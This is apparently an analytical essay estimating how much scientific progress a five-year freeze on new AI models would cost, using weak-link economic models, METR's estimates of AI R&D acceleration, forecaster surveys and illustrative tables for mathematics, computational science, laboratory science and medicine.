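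Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that all of these measures have weaknesses. Citation habits have changed, and AlphaFold doesn't score as disruptive on the first measure. Nobel committees may just have a longer queue of good work to reward. A constant number of breakthroughs also isn't a slowdown in the ordinary sense. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it clear that progress per researcher and per dollar has fallen, but less clear what has happened to total progress.

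Their explanation is more open to dispute than the trend. They partly blame the sheer number of papers, because scientists who can't keep up go on citing work that is already famous and overlook unfamiliar ideas.

The same trend would appear if discoveries got harder as people used up the easy ones. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this explains much, because new fields keep opening up with easy problems. But if it is even partly right, research needs more and more effort to keep the same pace, and AI supplies effort cheaply. Data from before language models can't show whether the benefit of the extra effort will outweigh the harm from the extra papers.

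They also argue that solving problems matters less than the understanding people gain while solving them. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that others left the field, even though many interesting questions remained. Something similar may be happening with the Erdős problems. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of them, told Quanta that he has stopped trying because "there is no point anymore" now that AI solves them.

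The unit distance problem is a good counterexample so far. Soon after OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. A count of solved problems would include both results, but it wouldn't show that people had understood the first well enough to produce the second. That understanding is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by progress.

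## How much science would be lost if no better models came?

Let *B(t)* be the discoveries people could reach by year *t* if better models kept arriving, and *E(t)* the discoveries they could reach by then if models were frozen. The loss is everything in *B(t)* that is not in *E(t)*. Nobody can observe it directly, because only one of the two futures will happen. Nor can it be measured from past trends, because models improved and their use spread at the same time. Estimating it requires a theory of how AI leads to discoveries and a forecast of how good AI would become without a freeze.

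### Research as a search

Many economists treat a new idea as a combination of old ones. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) build on this in a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. Their chapter is also called *AI in Science*. With *A* existing ideas there are *2ᴬ − 1* possible combinations, so 300 ideas give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Researchers can examine only a tiny part of these. The chapter assumes that the number they can examine is

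*J = ((2ᴬ)^φ − 1) / φ*

where *φ* measures how well researchers cope as the possibilities multiply. When the total number of combinations grows by 1%, *J* grows by roughly *φ*%. As *φ* approaches zero, *J* approaches 0.69*A*, which is 208 combinations for 300 ideas.

If each combination examined has a probability *r* of being good enough to pursue, the chance of finding at least one among *J* combinations is *1 − e^(−rJ)*. With *r* = 0.1% and *J* = 208, that chance is 19%. Doubling either *r* or *J* raises it to 34%. People with a frozen model can raise *J* by running more agents, while a better model might also raise *r* by choosing more promising combinations. As with repeated attempts, running more agents can make up for a worse model only if *r* is not zero.

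The results depend heavily on *φ*. If AI raised it from zero to just 0.05, researchers with 300 ideas could examine 655,340 combinations instead of 208. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that models like this easily produce explosive growth, and they restrict theirs to rule it out. The theory therefore describes how AI could help, but it can't be used to determine how much.

They also assume that human judgement will remain hard for AI to match for about ten years. In their account, scientists need judgement both to choose which combinations to examine and to recognise a good one. If they are right, people would still do much of that work even after a decade of new models, so a freeze would hold science back less than the models' other abilities suggest.

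A series of better models might also offset falling research productivity for longer than a frozen model could. In the chapter, knowledge grows at the rate *g = ωS*, where *S* is the number of scientists and *ω* is their productivity. Earlier studies cited in the chapter found that research productivity, measured this way, has been falling in many fields. Suppose wider use of frozen models eventually doubled *ω*. If *ω* then fell by, say, 5% a year, it would return to its original level in about 14 years. Better models could keep raising it.

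### The slowest stage

Agrawal and colleagues treat *ω* as the product of four factors, three for generating questions, ideas and designs and one for testing them. They warn that a bottleneck at any stage can lower productivity. But because the factors are multiplied, making one stage ten times as productive makes the whole process ten times as productive, however slow the other stages are.

*Weak-link* models put a limit on such gains. A standard formula is

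*Y = (Σ sᵢxᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

where *Y* is research output compared with today, *sᵢ* is the share of today's resources that goes to stage *i*, *xᵢ* is how many times more productive that stage becomes, and *Σ* means adding up all the stages. The shares add up to 1. The number *ρ* describes how well progress at one stage can make up for a lack of it at another. If *ρ* is negative, the slowest stage limits the whole.

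Suppose that each of the four stages uses a quarter of the resources, and AI makes every stage except testing ten times as productive. Multiplying the three gains together gives 1,000 times the output. The weak-link formula with *ρ* = −1 gives only 3.1 times, and output could never exceed 4 times its original level even if the other three stages became instantaneous. With *ρ* = −0.25, the same tenfold gains give 4.9 times the output, but the limit rises from 4 to 256 times. A good estimate of *ρ* is therefore much more important for predicting enormous gains than modest ones.

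The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this reasoning to the whole economy. He calculates that unlimited automation of all cognitive labour, which accounts for about a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50%. This matches the formula with *ρ* = −1, since 1 / (1 − ⅓) = 1.5. In a fuller model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, automation proceeds gradually, and output is 4% above its usual path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. If that is right, a freeze would hold back the economy fairly little for two decades, although it could still hold back a particular science a great deal.

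The formula also helps explain the output scenarios in Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), the full report behind *How scientists use Claude*. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), the report estimates that current AI, fully used, could take over 27% to 52% of researchers' hours on a new project, with a median of 38%. If that work were free and *ρ* = −1, output would rise by a factor of 1.37 to 2.08. The report's own figures for chemistry and statistics, 1.41 and 2.02, fall inside that range. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) notes that the report presents its figures as scenarios based on assumptions, not as forecasts.

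### Why Acemoglu and Amodei disagree

The NBER chapter contrasts two forecasts. In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that over ten years AI would add at most 0.90% to GDP and at most 0.55% to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. He left out revolutionary changes to science because they "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". In the same year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

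Agrawal and colleagues point out that chief executives of AI companies may be too optimistic, and that bold timelines help them raise money. But the two forecasts also rest on different assumptions about future models.

Acemoglu has to assume that models released by 2034 won't change science enough to affect the economy much by then. That could be true even if the models are very capable, because discoveries take years to reach factories and patients. AI's recent results in mathematics are weak evidence against him, since a proof can be a great achievement and still add almost nothing to GDP. If he is right, the science lost to a freeze on new models would do little economic harm over the period, though the freeze could prevent discoveries that people value for other reasons.

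In Amodei's forecast, the tenfold speed-up begins only after what he calls "powerful AI" arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer. If the frozen models fall short of it, a freeze would prevent most of the gain he forecasts.

He also has to assume that better models would make experiments more productive. Scientists in fields like biology spend about 40% of their time on physical work, so with *ρ* = −1, making everything else instantaneous would multiply output by only 2.5. For a tenfold increase, each hour of physical work would also have to produce four times as much knowledge. Models that chose much better experiments might achieve that, especially with robots to run them, but there is hardly any evidence yet that newer models raise the hit rate in laboratories.

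Estimates of how much progress would be lost over five years differ widely. At the pace Amodei describes, biologists with powerful AI would make 50 years of progress in that time. With frozen models and the 1.41-fold gain that Anthropic calculates for chemistry, they would make about seven, so they would lose about 43 years of progress. Someone who expects new models to change little would put the loss near zero.

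### Models that help to build models

AI now speeds up AI research, so a freeze would mean losing both the next model and the later ones it would have helped people build.

The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

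This measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores and has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR also saw stronger evidence than it could publish, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year.

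These rates allow a rough estimate of how much progress would be lost in a freeze. If the pace would otherwise stay at twice the old rate, five years without new models would mean losing ten years of progress at the old rate. The loss would be 6.5 years if the pace stayed at 1.3 times the old rate, and 15 years at three times. If the pace started at twice the old rate and rose by 20% a year, the loss would be about 16 years. Some of this progress has already happened inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump in April and an otherwise steady pace. Under the fixed-model condition, scientists outside the company would never get its unreleased models.

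Whether the pace keeps rising depends on what caused the acceleration. METR's guess is that about 80% of it now comes from AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what that would mean for Anthropic's researchers:

1. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the training uses that power. If only efficiency is speeding up, it has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
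2. Finding more efficient methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power doesn't change, researchers have to get two to three times as much done squared, or four to nine times.
3. The easiest improvements run out sooner when progress is faster, so keeping up the pace takes still more. Cotra's final guess is about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain. Kwa (2026), also at METR, starts from Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code was of similar quality, every economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

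Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more computing power for experiments. He models the rate of progress as proportional to *L^0.55 × C^0.45*, where *L* is research labour from people and AI and *C* is computing power for research. Making progress 2.5 times as fast would take 5.3 times as much labour if computing power stayed fixed, but only 2.5 times as much if computing power also grew 2.5 times. On this account, AI is responsible for less than half of the acceleration.

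In the short run, whether AI or computing power is the main cause of faster model development makes little difference to how much science a freeze would lose, since the forgone models would have been just as good either way. Over five years, the cause matters more. If it is mainly AI, each new model should raise the pace again, and the estimate of 16 years may be too low. If it is mainly computing power, the pace depends on how long companies can keep buying more of it.

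AI could still improve AI in some ways during a freeze. Frozen models could help people write better scaffolds, train specialised scientific models and run existing weights more cheaply, but they could not produce a better general model to do the next round of work.

Ten years of model progress would not produce ten years of scientific progress. METR's figures come mostly from tasks with clear answers, and a laboratory that already has more hypotheses than it can test may gain little from a much better model.

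### What forecasters expect

People close to the technology have recently underestimated its pace. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Both available surveys may underestimate it too, and neither seems to have included a question about what would happen if no new models came out.

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues compared the expectations of US adults and Anthropic's staff in *The AI expectations gap* (2026). According to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the samples were 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, surveyed in August 2026. Of the adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the employees.

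The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, so most of the 52-point gap probably comes from what they expect of later models. If so, many employees think a freeze would prevent such discoveries, or at least delay them. But the survey can't rule out that they expect current models to make these discoveries with more time and better software. The question was also only about whether AI will be *able* to make such a discovery, so a "yes" could be right even if AI made just one in mathematics and none in medicine.

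Sacher and colleagues also put each group's beliefs about work into Anthropic's economic model. The median result for US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the adults and 17.1% for the employees. The results differed mostly because the employees believed that AI saves much more time on each task. Both are far above the roughly 2% a year that output per person has grown over the past century and a half, and far above Acemoglu's estimate of less than 1% over a decade.

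Specialist forecasters expect a slower path. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute's definition requires a commercial system to beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

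The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives about a 20% chance by 2039, and the chance by December 2031 must be lower. By most of the panel's forecasts, a five-year freeze would probably end before such a system would have arrived anyway. We would still lose five years of ordinary improvements, which could be very valuable.

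The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, before most of the year's mathematical discoveries, and one of its other forecasts was nearly met before the survey closed. The experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 80% of software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. On 8 May, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached three hours and six minutes at that success rate.

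A more useful survey would ask each forecaster for two predictions, such as how many new drugs will enter trials by 2031 if model releases continue and how many if they stop today. The difference between the two would be a direct estimate of the loss.

### Five years in four fields

Without such a survey, the best approach is to state assumptions and work out what follows. The numbers below are illustrations, not forecasts. They compare a freeze on new models from December 2026 to December 2031 with two cases in which new models keep arriving.

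For computational and laboratory science, research output starts at 1 and rises steadily for five years. With frozen models, it reaches Anthropic's figure for widespread use of current AI, about 2 in computing and 1.4 in chemistry. In the fast case, it reaches Anthropic's figure for AI that does all the non-physical work, about 15 in computing and 3.5 in chemistry. In the slow case, it ends a tenth of the way from the frozen figure to the fast one.

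For mathematics, suppose 100 unsolved problems of some importance are within reach of the frozen models, and people use models to solve half of the reachable problems each year. A new model comes out every year from the second year on. Each new model brings another 10 problems within reach in the slow case and another 100 in the fast case.

| Field and unit | Frozen models | Slow improvement | Fast improvement |
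|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, problems solved | 97 | 128 | 403 |
| Computational science, years of work at today's pace | 7.5 | 10.8 | 40 |
| Laboratory physical science, years of work at today's pace | 6 | 6.5 | 11.3 |
| Clinical medicine, new drugs reaching patients | Usual number | Usual number | Usual number |

If models were frozen, mathematicians would lose between 24% and 76% of the solutions they could otherwise have had. They would solve 50 problems in the first year either way, but with frozen models the number would fall to about three in the fifth year. People would carry on with long searches, improve their scaffolds and learn to guide the models better. They would also have years of work understanding the proofs they already have. They would lose the solutions to problems that the frozen models have practically no chance of solving.

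The most important assumption for mathematics is how many more problems each new model can solve. Researchers could replace this assumption with data by testing every major model on a fixed list of open problems, with the same budget and several attempts at each problem, and publishing the failures. Epoch AI's test on Erdős conjectures is a start.

In computational science, which includes simulation, data analysis and algorithm design, the loss ranges from 30% to 81%. Agents would still write programs, run simulations and search for better algorithms, and specialised models of weather or atomic forces could keep improving. But agents built on existing foundation models would probably still need people to notice when a program has modelled the wrong system, so few projects would get from question to reliable answer without supervision.

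This estimate depends most on how much of the thinking AI would take over by 2031. The fast case assumes AI would take over all of it, which the forecasting panel would consider very unlikely by then. A trial could replace this assumption by giving similar research teams either a fixed model or the newest one for a year, then counting the correct results each team finished. Benchmark scores would not be enough because they leave out the time people spend finding mistakes.

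Laboratory physical science would lose much less, between 8% and 47%. Chemists and materials scientists could still build more automated laboratories, record their failed recipes and train specialised models on the results. They would lose whatever help better general models would have given with interpreting measurements, proposing theories and choosing experiments.

The loss could be well above 47% if each new generation of models substantially raised the hit rate, an effect the chemistry figures don't fully reflect. It could be close to 8% if the hit rate depended mainly on specialised models and good data. Comparing the laboratory hit rates of an old and a new general model on the same task would replace the assumption about hit rates with a measurement.

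In clinical medicine, a freeze would hardly affect which new drugs reach patients before 2032, because almost all of them already exist as candidates. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that developing a drug takes ten years on average and that AI might cut this to months or even weeks. The NBER chapter that quotes him warns that clinical trials may remain a bottleneck. If trials and approval take six of the ten years, a drug that a new model designed in one month at the end of 2027 would reach patients around the start of 2034.

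The loss would therefore come later. During the freeze, doctors could still use existing models to find new uses for approved drugs, plan trials and look for suitable patients, and trials already under way would finish. But from about 2034, patients would go without the drugs that better models would have designed between 2027 and 2031. If one candidate in ten succeeds in trials and better models could raise that to two, a freeze would halve the number of new drugs from those years, even if better models did not make trials any shorter.

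In medicine, the most important assumption is therefore about whether drug candidates chosen by better models would fail less often in people. Replacing that assumption with data would require a public register of every drug candidate that AI helped to choose, with the model's name and date and the result of each trial. Even if companies started one now, the first useful comparison between model generations would probably take until the early 2030s.
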